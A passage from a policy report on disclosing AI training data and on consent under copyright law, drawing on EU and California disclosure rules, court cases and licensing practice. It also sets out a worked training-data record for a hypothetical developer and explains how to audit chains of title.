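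The government removed the amendments in the Commons. In May the Lords voted by 272 to 125 for a shorter transparency duty, which the Commons rejected on the ground that it would involve public spending. The Lords tried several more versions and gave way in June. The resulting Act required ministers only to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, which they did in March 2026.

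Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, opened in April 2026 and called for a statutory duty to disclose copyright works in enough detail for creators to identify their own. It gathered over 10,000 signatures, which entitled it to a government reply. In that reply, dated 27 August, the government accepted that greater transparency "can help right holders assert their rights". It said that the March report had found support for transparency among the creative industries but disagreement over what developers should disclose. The government is now looking at best practice on "input transparency", its term for openness about training data, as part of a wider review of how creators can control the use of their work online.

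The reply did not rule out a statutory duty, but gave no date for deciding on one. The government wants to know what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide. Both questions are sensible, and the summaries companies have already published in Europe and California help answer them.

### What companies have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries that followed the EU template. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although the duty to publish one had applied to new models since August 2025. They found four from smaller developers and assessed a similar document that Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model.

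The five documents were graded on 242 small checks drawn from the template, such as whether the provider had given a contact address, with more weight on the important ones. One evaluator scored each document and a second reviewed the scores. "Transparency" measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measured whether people could find and understand it.

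| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Small teams can evidently complete the template well. Microsoft's document was sparse, and in response to one item about public data, the company said that it follows the law on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as an EU summary.

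The grades give little indication of whether a creator could find her work, since a company could score well by completing every field in the template without mentioning her. The evaluators also could not compare the summaries with the underlying data. Other disclosure schemes have the same weakness. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 fact sheets that AI vendors had completed for American local governments and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Many vendors treated the sheets as marketing, and the coalition that collected them mainly checked that they were complete. Those sheets were voluntary and covered finished products, so they are only partly comparable to legally required disclosures about training data.

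The large developers published documents about their training data in California. Shen and colleagues report that Anthropic's document was the most detailed and tried to cover every topic. OpenAI's document listed publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted a brief statement for all its generative AI services, saying that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. The researchers concluded that none of the documents was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

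Google's use of "may" shows how a company can comply by disclosing too much. Shen and colleagues give the example of sesame. After American law required food labels to declare it, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies faced less risk from declaring it than from leaving it out. Similarly, a developer that says every dataset may be in copyright faces little risk from the regulator but gives creators nothing they can use. A British code should therefore require a definite answer for each group of data, with "unknown" as a separate answer that the developer has to explain.

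### Enforcement and the xAI case

A developer can lose far more money by disclosing its training data than by withholding it. California's penalty for breaking its disclosure law, AB 2013, is at most $2,500 per violation. The law does not name an agency to enforce it, though the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 for each of about 480,000 titles, to settle a claim over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Shen and colleagues argue that a rational developer may prefer breaking the disclosure law to giving evidence to people who could sue it.

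Food labelling shows the risk of leaving such a duty unchecked. In 1994 American regulators sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. They later stopped this sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the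 Office. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright rules. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Elon Musk's xAI published a broad summary in California but sued to block the law, AB 2013. It argued that the law was too vague, compelled it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and took its trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as likely to be commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that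 he did not rule the law constitutional.

xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of the company at the hearing on 18 November, and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One judge did ask California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty remains in force.

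The judge's concern is still useful to a British drafter, even though Britain has no First Amendment and its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The Californian summary must address matters "including, but not limited to" the 12 topics, so a developer cannot be sure when it has disclosed enough. A closed list of fields would be fairer to companies and easier to enforce.

### A record for the example developer

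The front page of the example developer's record might look like this:

| Source | Trillion tokens | Share | Collected | Basis claimed | Detail kept behind this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 10.0 | 66.7% | January 2023 to June 2025 | No contract; site had not objected | Address, date and site's instructions to crawlers |
| Licensed news and books | 0.8 | 5.3% | March 2024 to May 2025 | Signed licences | Title, publisher and contract number |
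| Code | 1.5 | 10.0% | January to June 2025 | Open-source licences | Repository, version and licence |
| Synthetic data | 2.0 | 13.3% | February to July 2025 | Generated by the developer | Generating model, prompt and source documents |
| User data | 0.7 | 4.7% | January 2024 to June 2025 | Terms of service | Product, date and user's privacy setting |
| Total | 15.0 | 100% | | | |

Signed licences cover 0.8 of the 15 trillion tokens, or 5.3%. The code came with public licences, which nobody signs individually, and users accepted terms of service. Adding those two groups raises the total with some form of permission to 3 trillion tokens, or 20%. Much of the crawl may also be out of copyright or come from sites that welcome reuse, so the table does not show that the developer stole everything without a signed licence. Whether silence from the remaining owners counts as consent depends on the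 rule Parliament chooses.

The percentage also depends on how the developer counts. Leaving out synthetic data raises the licensed share to 6.2%. Repetition can change it more, because developers often train several times on material they consider good, and each pass adds to the token total. If the 0.8 trillion licensed tokens were 0.2 trillion used four times, and the developer trained on everything else once, it would have 14.4 trillion distinct tokens and licences for only 1.4% of them. The code should require the percentage both with and without repeats.

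User data can also contain other people's work. If a user pastes a chapter of a novel into a chatbot, the user has accepted the terms of service but the novelist has not. The developer cannot read every conversation, but it can search conversations for long passages from books it already holds and remove the matches.

### Datasets, domains, files or works

The front page is too general for a creator, so the code must specify what each entry behind it represents. A list of datasets would give an official a quick overview, but it would have the Books3 problem. A list of domains would help publishers that put everything on their own site, but it would do little for a freelance journalist who writes for 20 newspapers or a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's pages.

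Developers usually don't have the information to produce the list of works that creators would prefer. Copyright in Britain arises without registration, so there is no official catalogue to match against the data. Most web pages and photographs also lack standard numbers like those assigned to books. A single news page may contain an article, three photographs and a quoted poem, each with a different owner, and a novel may appear in several editions and in hundreds of extracts.

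The most practical record for a developer to keep has one entry per file. An entry for a web page could hold its address, the download date, the site's instructions to crawlers that day, any licence notice, the addresses of deleted copies, and the number of times the model trained on it. At about 300 bytes an entry, 9 billion pages would take 2.7 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. The expense is in changing the data preparation software to carry this information through every step, which is far easier to do before a crawl than afterwards.

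Creators could then search the file record without anyone publishing its 9 billion lines. A novelist would enter a title or paste a passage and receive any matching entries, with their dates and legal basis. Books, music, films and licensed articles could also have entries for individual works, since the developer's contracts should already list the titles.

The results of a passage search depend on how a match is defined. A search for any shared run of 13 words would flag a page that quotes the same line of Shakespeare as the novel. Requiring a longer passage and reporting how much of it matched would reduce false alarms, but the search would still miss paraphrases and even a translation of the whole book. Shen and colleagues also point out that nobody can verify the answers without access to the underlying data, so the regulator would need to run some searches itself. A search covers only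 what the developer recorded, and statistical tests of the model can detect only some omissions.

A search tool may also change companies' behaviour more than a public summary does. Shen and colleagues doubt that consumers will punish a developer for its data practices, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can and customers have few alternatives. But a rights holder that can search the record, such as a publisher that finds 40,000 of its articles there, knows what to ask payment for or mention in a claim.

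### Synthetic data

A developer can hide a source by having a model rewrite it. The example developer might have a model turn a newspaper article from its crawl into ten questions and answers. These could teach the new model most of the article's facts without repeating a sentence, and a search for the newspaper's words would find nothing. The record would list the text as the developer's own output, which is true but leaves out the newspaper.

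If 1.5 trillion of the developer's 2 trillion synthetic tokens came from rewriting crawled pages, the record should link those tokens to the pages. Keeping each prompt and the address of its source document would be enough. For text the model produced without a source document, such as solutions to computer-generated arithmetic problems, the record needs only the model's name and a description of the task.

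AB 2013 requires a developer to say whether it used synthetic data. The EU template goes further, with separate fields for data-generating models that are on the market and those that are not. Hugging Face's summary, though good, left out one of these fields. Neither rule would enable a newspaper to trace its article.

When the generating model belongs to another company, the developer may also have a reason to conceal its name. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, so a developer that names an OpenAI model could be admitting a breach of contract. The code should still require the developer to give the model's name and version and, as with an adapted model, to cite the other company's filing.

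### Models already trained

A duty that applied only to new models would not cover the models millions of people already use, but developers may not have the records to comply for older models. Stability had limited records, which made it hard for Getty to trace what had happened, and this is probably not unusual.

Developers can rebuild some records. A developer that used a Common Crawl archive and kept its filtering software and settings can rerun them to closely approximate the original list. Contracts and invoices identify purchased data, and crawler logs may still show which addresses the company visited. The list of titles in the Anthropic settlement shows that a developer's old files can reveal hundreds of thousands of individual books, although downloading a book does not prove that a model trained on it.

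Outsiders can sometimes help compile the record. Stable Diffusion's developers drew on LAION-5B, a public list of nearly 6 billion image addresses with captions, and photographers could search it for their own pictures. But the list did not contain the images themselves, and some of the addresses no longer work or now lead to a different picture. In a lawsuit that authors brought against OpenAI, an American court allowed them to inspect training data directly. Direct inspection gives the best evidence available, but few individual creators can afford such a lawsuit.

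The EU gives providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries. If a provider cannot recover some of the information despite its best efforts, it must state and justify the gap. Britain could adopt the same rule and require developers to mark each entry as recorded at the time, reconstructed later or unknown. Suppose the example developer's previous model trained on 8 trillion tokens, and the company can trace 5 trillion through crawl archives and 1 trillion through contracts. It should record the remaining 2 trillion, a quarter of the total, as unknown, and not spread them across the known sources or count them as data used with consent.

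## Deciding what counts as consent

The example developer's training data record shows that it relies on signed licences for news and books, public licences for code, and terms of service for user data. For the web crawl, which supplied two thirds of its tokens, it relies on no site having objected. Clause 5 of the Holmes Bill would require the developer to assure a regulator that it used all of this data by "informed consent". Whether it could honestly give that assurance depends on how the code defines consent.

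### Licences, personal data and platform terms

A copyright licence is the owner's permission to use a work in a way the law otherwise reserves to the owner, such as copying it. It usually sets a price, a period and the permitted uses. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Getty Images negotiates individual licences that define how a customer may use its pictures in AI.

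Under data protection law, consent comes from the person the data describe, who may not own any copyright. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear action. The person can withdraw it at any time.

A user who accepts a platform's terms enters a contract with the platform. Reddit's terms, for example, support deals that let Google and OpenAI train on its members' posts. But the contract binds only the member who accepted it, so it does not cover someone else's poem that the member pasted into a post.

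One item can need more than one of these permissions, while another needs none:

| Item | Copyright | Personal data | Platform terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photograph that the couple post on a social network | Photographer's licence | Lawful ground for using the guests' faces | Accepted by the couple only |
| Member's post about her own illness | Her licence, usually granted through the platform's terms | Lawful ground, with stricter rules for health data | Accepted by her |
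| Chapter on a novelist's own website | Licence from her or her publisher | Usually nothing | None |
| Table of rainfall readings | Nothing for the facts, though the database may have protection | Nothing | Any terms the site imposes |
| Dickens novel | Nothing | Nothing | None |

Data protection law also allows companies to use personal data without consent if they have another lawful ground. In December 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, concluded that developers who scrape the web for training data would have to rely on "legitimate interests". To use this ground, a developer must show that it has a legitimate purpose, that it needs the data, and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. If "informed consent" in clause 5 had its data protection meaning, no developer could truthfully give the assurance for a large web crawl.

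The developer should therefore say which permission it had for each group of data, or that it needed none, as with the Dickens novel.

### Whether silence can be informed

Clause 5(2) would let ministers treat consent as implied unless the owner opts out. The law already recognises implied permission in some situations. The UK government's example is someone who emails a company and so implicitly allows it to store and search the email. The inference is reasonable because the sender chose to write to the company and knows what companies do with email. But someone who put a short story online in 2009 knew that people would read it and that search engines would index it, and could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on it.

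An owner's silence is evidence of her wishes only if she knew about the planned use, had the means and time to object, and could expect the developer to comply. Even then, data protection law does not accept silence as consent. Clause 5 of the Bill as introduced in 2023 also uses "informed consent" for customers, who must have a chance to give or withhold it "in advance". Clause 5(2) applies to customers too, so ministers could treat a customer's silence as informed consent to an AI product.

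The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI defended ChatGPT's tool for reading live web pages in court, partly by arguing that sites that had not opted out had given it an implied licence. The judge had not ruled by 5 November. A ruling for OpenAI on this point would not establish implied consent to training, because a site may tolerate a chatbot that sends it readers but object to training.

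The settlement over Anthropic's pirated books, which received final approval on 20 July 2026, suggests that silence can be weak evidence of consent. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that by April owners had claimed for 91.3% of the works covered and opted out for 1,802. Nobody had done either for the remaining 8%, or about 40,000 works. Their owners were offered a substantial payment, and a court supervised the programme to notify them, but many had probably not heard of the settlement, had died or could not agree with their co-owners. A website owner who never edits the file that instructs crawlers has usually received neither notice nor an offer, so her silence is even weaker evidence.

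If ministers allowed implied consent, the regulations should require a developer to announce its crawler's name and purpose, wait a fixed period such as 60 days, and provide a simple way to object. If the developer has not done this, it should declare "no objection found", because it can prove that, whereas "informed consent" would be a guess about what the owner thinks.

### The four options in the British consultation

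The government considered similar choices for copyright law in a consultation from December 2024 to February 2025. For an unlicensed novel that is freely and lawfully available online, a company training in Britain would be in the following position under each option:

| Option | Position on the novel | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | Needs a licence unless an existing exception applies | 10% |
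| 1: licences in all cases | Needs a licence, with stronger measures to enforce this | 81% |
| 2: broad exception | Needs no licence for data mining | 0.5% of online replies |
| 3: exception with opt-out | Needs no licence unless the owner has reserved her rights in a form software can read | 3% |

The figures for options 0, 1 and 3 include preferences that officials found in emailed replies. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) had counted only the online survey, in which 88% supported option 1. In both counts, 3% supported option 3, which the government had preferred.

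The consultation percentages show that creators were well organised and strongly opposed to an opt-out, but they do not measure what the public or the AI industry wanted. More than 3,000 of about 11,500 replies used templates circulated by campaigners and other organisations, and many more creators than technology companies took part. Most of the technology sector favoured option 2 or 3.

In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for option 3, an exception with an opt-out for owners, and did not choose another option. Creators had argued that opting out was too difficult, so most of their works would remain available to developers. Several developers had predicted that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be useless. Both groups could be partly right, because a large publisher can pay someone to manage its opt-outs but an illustrator usually cannot. The exception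 would then apply mostly to the work of people with the least money to protect it. According to Mondaq, the biggest obstacle was the lack of reliable standards for expressing, monitoring and enforcing an opt-out.

The government is now considering narrower exceptions, for example for scientific research that does not produce competing works. Until Parliament changes the law, British copyright law remains as described in option 0. If a minister used clause 5(2) to count silence as consent, developers' declarations would follow a rule that the government had just stopped preferring for copyright.

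### What European and American law would let a developer say

The EU's copyright directive of 2019 has two exceptions for data mining. Research organisations can mine works to which they have lawful access, and owners cannot opt out. Anyone else can copy and mine such works, even commercially, unless the owner has expressly reserved her rights (DLA Piper, 2026). For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. European courts are still deciding how far these exceptions apply to generative AI.

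Courts have also had to decide whether a machine can read a reservation of rights written in ordinary language. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued the non-profit LAION over a picture it had downloaded from a stock agency's website while building a dataset. The site's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION, partly because it was not satisfied that software in 2021 could have recognised such wording as a reservation of rights.

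A developer relying on the EU rule could therefore attest, "We had lawful access to this page on 4 March 2024 and found no machine-readable reservation," but it could not attest that the author agreed. LAION could have made much the same statement about Kneschke's photograph, even though he objected and sued.

Under American law, a developer can defend unlicensed copying as fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) stresses that the courts in the two best-known generative AI cases considered whether unauthorised use was fair, not whether the authors had authorised it. So a developer that wins on fair use has shown that it did not need consent, but has not shown that it had consent.

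Developers largely won both of those cases in June 2025. In Bartz v Anthropic, Judge Alsup found that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a general library was not. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out that he did not decide whether downloading pirated books only for training could be fair use. In Kadrey v Meta, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had produced no meaningful evidence that AI writing would flood the market for their books. He warned that such training would often be illegal if authors brought better evidence.

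On 29 September 2026, Thomson Reuters won the first federal appeals court decision on fair use in AI training. The company had refused to license content from Westlaw, its legal research service, to ROSS Intelligence, a competitor. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), ROSS then got its training material through a third party. The third party had written about 25,000 memos using Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' summaries of points of law. ROSS could have used the freely available judgments instead, and National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

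The ruling does not settle the law on chatbots. ROSS's program returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new, and Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that the court expressly distinguished it from generative AI. But the court also counted harm to a developing market for licences to train AI on headnotes. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the two Californian decisions, where the judges refused to count lost training fees as relevant harm. If other courts follow the appeals court, every licence a developer signs could help creators prove that the market exists.

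The example developer could therefore attest in America that it believes its training was fair use and that it bought or lawfully downloaded its copies. The statement about how it got its copies is more useful to a British regulator because it is a matter of fact. The fair use statement is a legal opinion that a court may later reject, so a code should ask the developer to label it as one.

### How owners object, and who does the objecting

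Most opt-outs use robots.txt, a text file that a website's owner places at the top level of the site. It lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each may visit. A crawler is supposed to read the file first, but the file cannot block one that ignores it. The owner must also know the crawler's name, and a new company can start crawling under a name the owner has never heard of.

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is trying to fix the naming problem. Its proposal would let a site refuse a type of use, such as training, no matter who runs the crawler. In March 2026 the group still disagreed about important points, including how to treat chatbots that fetch pages to answer a question.

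Really Simple Licensing adds licence terms to robots.txt, so a site's owner can ask for payment as well as refuse crawling. Content Credentials can attach a "do not train" tag to a single picture. Registries let owners list their works centrally, which can help even when a dataset already contains them. The European Commission is studying whether to build one. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, can block crawlers on its network rather than rely on their operators to honour a request.

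Many large sites now object to AI crawling. BuzzStream, a marketing software company, checked 100 leading British and American news sites around the end of 2025 and found that 79% blocked at least one training crawler. The UK government cites Cloudflare's finding that sites completely excluded AI crawlers more often than any other kind in 2025. It also cites a fifteenfold rise in AI crawling that year, but Cloudflare's figure covers pages fetched in response to users' requests, not pages collected for training.

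Compliance with robots.txt seems to be getting worse, though the figures are rough. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that about 13% of requests from AI bots to its customers' sites ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit profits from publishers' concern about scraping, and its count includes bots fetching pages for users, which some companies say robots.txt does not cover. Researchers at Duke University, who have no such commercial interest, found in 2025 that bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions and that some AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

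The EU's code of practice commits companies that sign it to follow robots.txt and identify other machine-readable reservations. Even full compliance would not ensure that creators had consented, because whoever runs a site decides what goes in its robots.txt file. Suppose a photographer's picture appears on ten news sites, each with an independent 79% chance of blocking the example developer's crawler. The chance that all ten block it is 0.79¹⁰, or about 9%. The crawler would probably find at least one copy without breaking any site's instructions, even if the photographer had refused everyone who asked her. A newspaper can also block a crawler even though a freelance contributor would be happy to have her articles used.

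Rights holders told the government that an objection should follow the work wherever it appears. The Association of Photographers pointed out that tags attached to a file are often lost when someone uploads it to a platform. Developers prefer signals tied to a location, which a crawler can check as it downloads a page. Making objections follow the work would require a registry and software that recognises copies, which would miss some altered copies and wrongly flag some other works. Until such a system works, a developer that reports "no objection found" should name the site and should not attribute the decision to the author.

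A shared archive weakens the link further. Common Crawl's crawler follows the instructions addressed to Common Crawl, so a site that blocked only the example developer's crawler could still end up in the developer's corpus through the archive. The developer can avoid this by checking the archived pages against the sites' instructions to its own crawler before training.

### Whether licensing can supply a frontier model

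Seeking permission for every item would take a great deal of work. The example developer's crawl covered 30 million domains. If it took one hour per domain to find the owner, explain the request and record the answer, the work would occupy 15,000 people for a year. Many owners would not reply, and many pages contain work by people other than the domain owner.

Price is another obstacle. HarperCollins reportedly offered authors a deal worth $5,000 per title for AI training, split equally between author and publisher. A book of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens. At that rate, $1 billion would license 200,000 such books, or 27 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the example developer's corpus. Ordinary web pages are worth far less than books, so this rate can't be used to price the whole corpus, but it shows why Anthropic and others say they could not license everything.

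Creators reply that developers have hardly tried to license work, and the Publishers Association cites a report that developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licences. Developers do pay for good material. News Corp's deal with OpenAI brings in an estimated £40 million a year, and the American publisher Wiley has reportedly earned $21 million to $23 million from several deals. But researchers at the University of Glasgow found that news publishers accounted for 68% of deals announced between March 2023 and February 2025, and many deals cover private or restricted archives. These deals are therefore weak evidence that a developer could license millions of small public websites.

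Collective licensing could reduce the number of negotiations, because one organisation sells a single licence on behalf of many owners and divides the money among them. British collecting organisations represented more than 600,000 rights holders in 2024–25 and paid them over £2.5 billion. In March 2026, the Copyright Licensing Agency and two partner bodies were developing a licence for training generative AI. Apart from deals by Merlin, which represents independent record labels, no such collective licence was then available in Britain. Record companies say they earn much more by negotiating directly, and Meta told the government that pressure to license collectively would make Britain unattractive.

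Ministers can also allow a collecting organisation to extend a licence to owners who are not its members, unless those owners opt out. No British scheme of this kind is in operation. Such a scheme would still rely on owners' silence, but it would be better than presuming consent when a website carries no objection, because the organisation would have to show that it represented the field and owners could claim payment.

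Experiments with open data suggest what a developer could do without unlicensed work. In 2025 researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that they believed to be openly licensed or out of copyright. They used it to train Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, and it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size from 2023. By the six-operations rule, training Comma took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, or roughly 1/430 of the example model's total. The result shows that a small model can do well on open data, but not whether the approach works at the frontier. Common Corpus, one of the largest open collections, has about 2 trillion tokens, whereas the example developer used 15 trillion.

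Apertus, the Swiss model whose training summary scored so well, was trained under a less demanding rule. Its developers excluded sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even from archives collected years before those sites objected. This removed about 8% of the English data. The version with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, came close to the best models with fully public training data but was well behind the leading commercial ones. In a separate experiment with small models, Swiss researchers found that excluding such sites had almost no effect on general knowledge but weakened performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

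A developer can therefore respect objections on the open web at modest cost, at least while most sites do not object. There is no comparable evidence that a developer could build a frontier language model using only data for which it had express consent. A code that demanded such consent for every item would effectively ban current training methods, and Parliament should debate it as a ban. A more practical duty would require developers to respect objections, get licences where the law requires them, and declare what share of the data had express permission.

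### Orphan works

An orphan work is one whose copyright owner is unknown or impossible to find, such as an unsigned photograph in a local archive. Nobody can give the developer consent for it, but the work may still be in copyright. The British government can license an orphan work after the applicant has made a diligent search for the owner. The licence lasts up to seven years and covers only the United Kingdom.

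Searching for the owner of each work is practical for a museum that wants to print 20 photographs. If a developer wanted a million works and each search took an hour, the searches would occupy 500 people for a year. The licence might also expire while the model was still in use. An extended collective licence might suit large numbers better, if the collecting organisation set money aside for owners who came forward later.

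When a developer uses a licensed work whose owner cannot be traced, it should record that the licence came from the state or the collective scheme and that the owner was not found. It should not record a failed search as consent, because developers would then have a reason to search badly.

### Withdrawal after training

Removing a book from a dataset is easy, but it doesn't change a model already trained on the book. Machine unlearning methods can reduce the book's influence on the model, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed all of it. Retraining the model without the book is reliable, but using 10,000 chips for three and a half months at $2 an hour per chip costs about $50 million. No developer would spend that much to remove one novel.

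OpenAI told the government that if owners could object at any time, each training run would require new legal checks, possibly followed by removals and retraining. This is a good argument against making developers retrain a finished model after every objection, but a weaker one against checking before each new run, which Apertus's developers managed with far less money. A sensible rule would apply a withdrawal from the next run onward and give the developer perhaps 30 days to remove the work from stored datasets. The developer should record the date of withdrawal so that it does not claim consent for the next model.

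A licence or the law may give the owner further rights. A contract may require the developer to stop using a model when the licence ends, and the code should not override that requirement. Under data protection law, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, but the developer must stop any use that relied on that consent. Whether it must also change the model depends on whether the parameters still contain personal data, which experts dispute.

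### Consent given before anyone foresaw AI training

Old agreements often give a company broad rights without mentioning AI. In 2023 Adobe released Firefly, an image generator trained partly on pictures from its stock photography service. Adobe relied on the licence contributors had already accepted, but some complained that they had never agreed to help train a competitor. Adobe later paid bonuses to eligible contributors. Adobe may well have had the legal right to use the pictures, but a photographer who accepted the terms in 2015 had little reason to think about image generators.

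The Council of Music Makers, which represents British songwriters, performers and producers, asked the government to require consent that is "explicit, specific and meaningful" and not inferred from old contracts. If this applied to every contract, companies would have to contact many people again, including the heirs of some who had died. HarperCollins has shown that a publisher can ask its living authors, although it offered them $2,500, which gave them more reason to reply than a letter with no offer would.

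A code could accept an old general licence as evidence that copying was lawful and leave disputes about what the contract covers to the courts. It should count the licence as informed consent only if its terms mentioned machine learning or the owner later confirmed her agreement. Parliament could set a date after which creators should reasonably have known about AI training, but no single date would suit both a music publisher with lawyers and a retired poet.

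The lack of an objection to an older crawl calls for the same caution. The example developer began crawling in January 2023. If it did not publish its crawler's name until August, as happened with OpenAI's GPTBot, no site could have refused it by name for the first seven months. For pages collected in those months, even a declaration of "no objection found" would be misleading unless the developer checked the sites' instructions again before training.

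## Tracing permission back to the original rights holder

The example developer's best evidence of consent is its signed licences for news and books, which make up 5.3% of its tokens. But a licence proves permission only if the company that granted it had the right to do so. A dataset seller might license an article without the consent of the freelance journalist who still owns it. To check that the company had the right to license a work, an auditor follows the chain of title, the contracts and transfers linking the original rights holder to whoever licensed the work to the developer. The original rights holder is the person or body that first held the rights, often the author.

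### Auditing a single book

Suppose the example developer licensed a collection of ebooks from a distributor in May 2024, and the auditor picks a crime novel from 1998.

The auditor begins by identifying the work. The training data record gives a title, a publisher and a contract number, but the auditor should also open the file, because it may contain a translation, an introduction or illustrations, each with its own copyright and possibly its own owner.

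The auditor then works out who owned the novel's copyright on the day the developer copied it. British law presumes that the person named on the title page is the author unless someone proves otherwise, so the auditor starts with that name. Since 1998 the author may have sold the copyright, died, or recovered rights she once gave to a publisher.

The next step is to check the four contracts in this case: the author's agreement with her publisher, the sale of that publisher to a larger one in 2009, the larger publisher's deal with the distributor, and the distributor's licence to the developer. In Britain a transfer of copyright must be in writing and signed by or on behalf of the owner transferring it, so if nobody can show that a signed transfer ever existed, the chain of permission breaks there. A non-exclusive licence can be oral or implied, so a missing document at that step does not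 settle whether permission was given.

Every contract in the chain from the rights holder to the developer has to cover training. If the publisher only allowed the distributor to sell ebooks to readers, the distributor had no training rights to pass on, however broad its contract with the developer. Territory can also be a problem, because British publishers often hold rights only for the United Kingdom and the Commonwealth, while the developer may have done its copying in Virginia. The licence period must include the training run, and the contract should say whether the developer can keep using the model after the licence ends.

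Finally, the auditor writes to the owner and asks whether she held the rights on that date and agreed to the use. Her reply may reveal a document missing from the publisher's files, such as a letter returning the rights to her when the book went out of print. Publishers sometimes lose track of such letters. NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout* reports that HarperCollins claimed part of the money due for April Henry's first novel, published in 1999, although Henry says the rights returned to her in 2007.

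### A photograph, a song and a forum post

A news photograph often has a shorter chain, but the first owner is harder to identify. A newspaper normally owns the copyright in pictures taken by its staff, while a freelance photographer owns the copyright in hers unless she signs it away. The client usually owns the copyright in a picture commissioned before August 1989.

The chain of permission tends to break at the newspaper. For example, a newspaper might pay a picture agency to print a photograph once, in 2016, and later sell its whole archive, including the photograph, to a dataset seller. The newspaper could license its reporters' articles but not the photograph. If the file still has a credit line, an auditor can use it to spot the problem and ask the agency what it licensed.

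A song involves at least two sets of rights, one in the words and music and another in the recording. A record company can usually license the recording, but the songwriters or their music publishers must license the song. Gaps in permission usually occur in the song rights, because a hit may have four writers with three publishers. Where several people jointly own a British copyright, all of them must agree to a licence. In the United States, one joint owner can usually grant a non-exclusive licence alone, so one owner's consent may be enough for training in California but not in London.

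For a forum post, permission passes from the member to the platform and then to the developer. The auditor needs the terms that applied when the member posted, along with any later version she accepted. Her identity is the weak point because the platform may know only a pseudonym and an old email address. The platform also cannot tell whether she wrote the post or copied it, and few people will answer a message about something they posted many years earlier. An auditor can check that the platform's terms allowed the licence, but should record the authorship as unconfirmed.

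### What identifiers, registries and credentials supply

Standard identifiers make the first two steps of the audit much faster:

| Identifier or register | What it identifies | What the auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard Book Number (ISBN) | One edition of a book, so the hardback and the ebook have different numbers | Who owns the copyright |
| International Standard Recording Code (ISRC) | One sound recording | Who owns the recording now, and who owns the song |
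| International Standard Name Identifier (ISNI) | A person or organisation under a particular public name | Which rights that person still holds |
| International Standard Content Code (ISCC) | The content of a file | Who made it and who owns it |
| US copyright registration | A work and whoever claimed it at registration | Later transfers, which owners need not record |
| Collecting society's database | Members' works and the share each member claims | Whether the member authorised AI training |

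The ISCC differs from the others because software computes it from the file itself. Unlike an ordinary hash, it changes only slightly when the file changes slightly, so a photographer's picture can still match after a website compresses it and removes her name. A match shows that two files have nearly the same content, but not that either is licensed.

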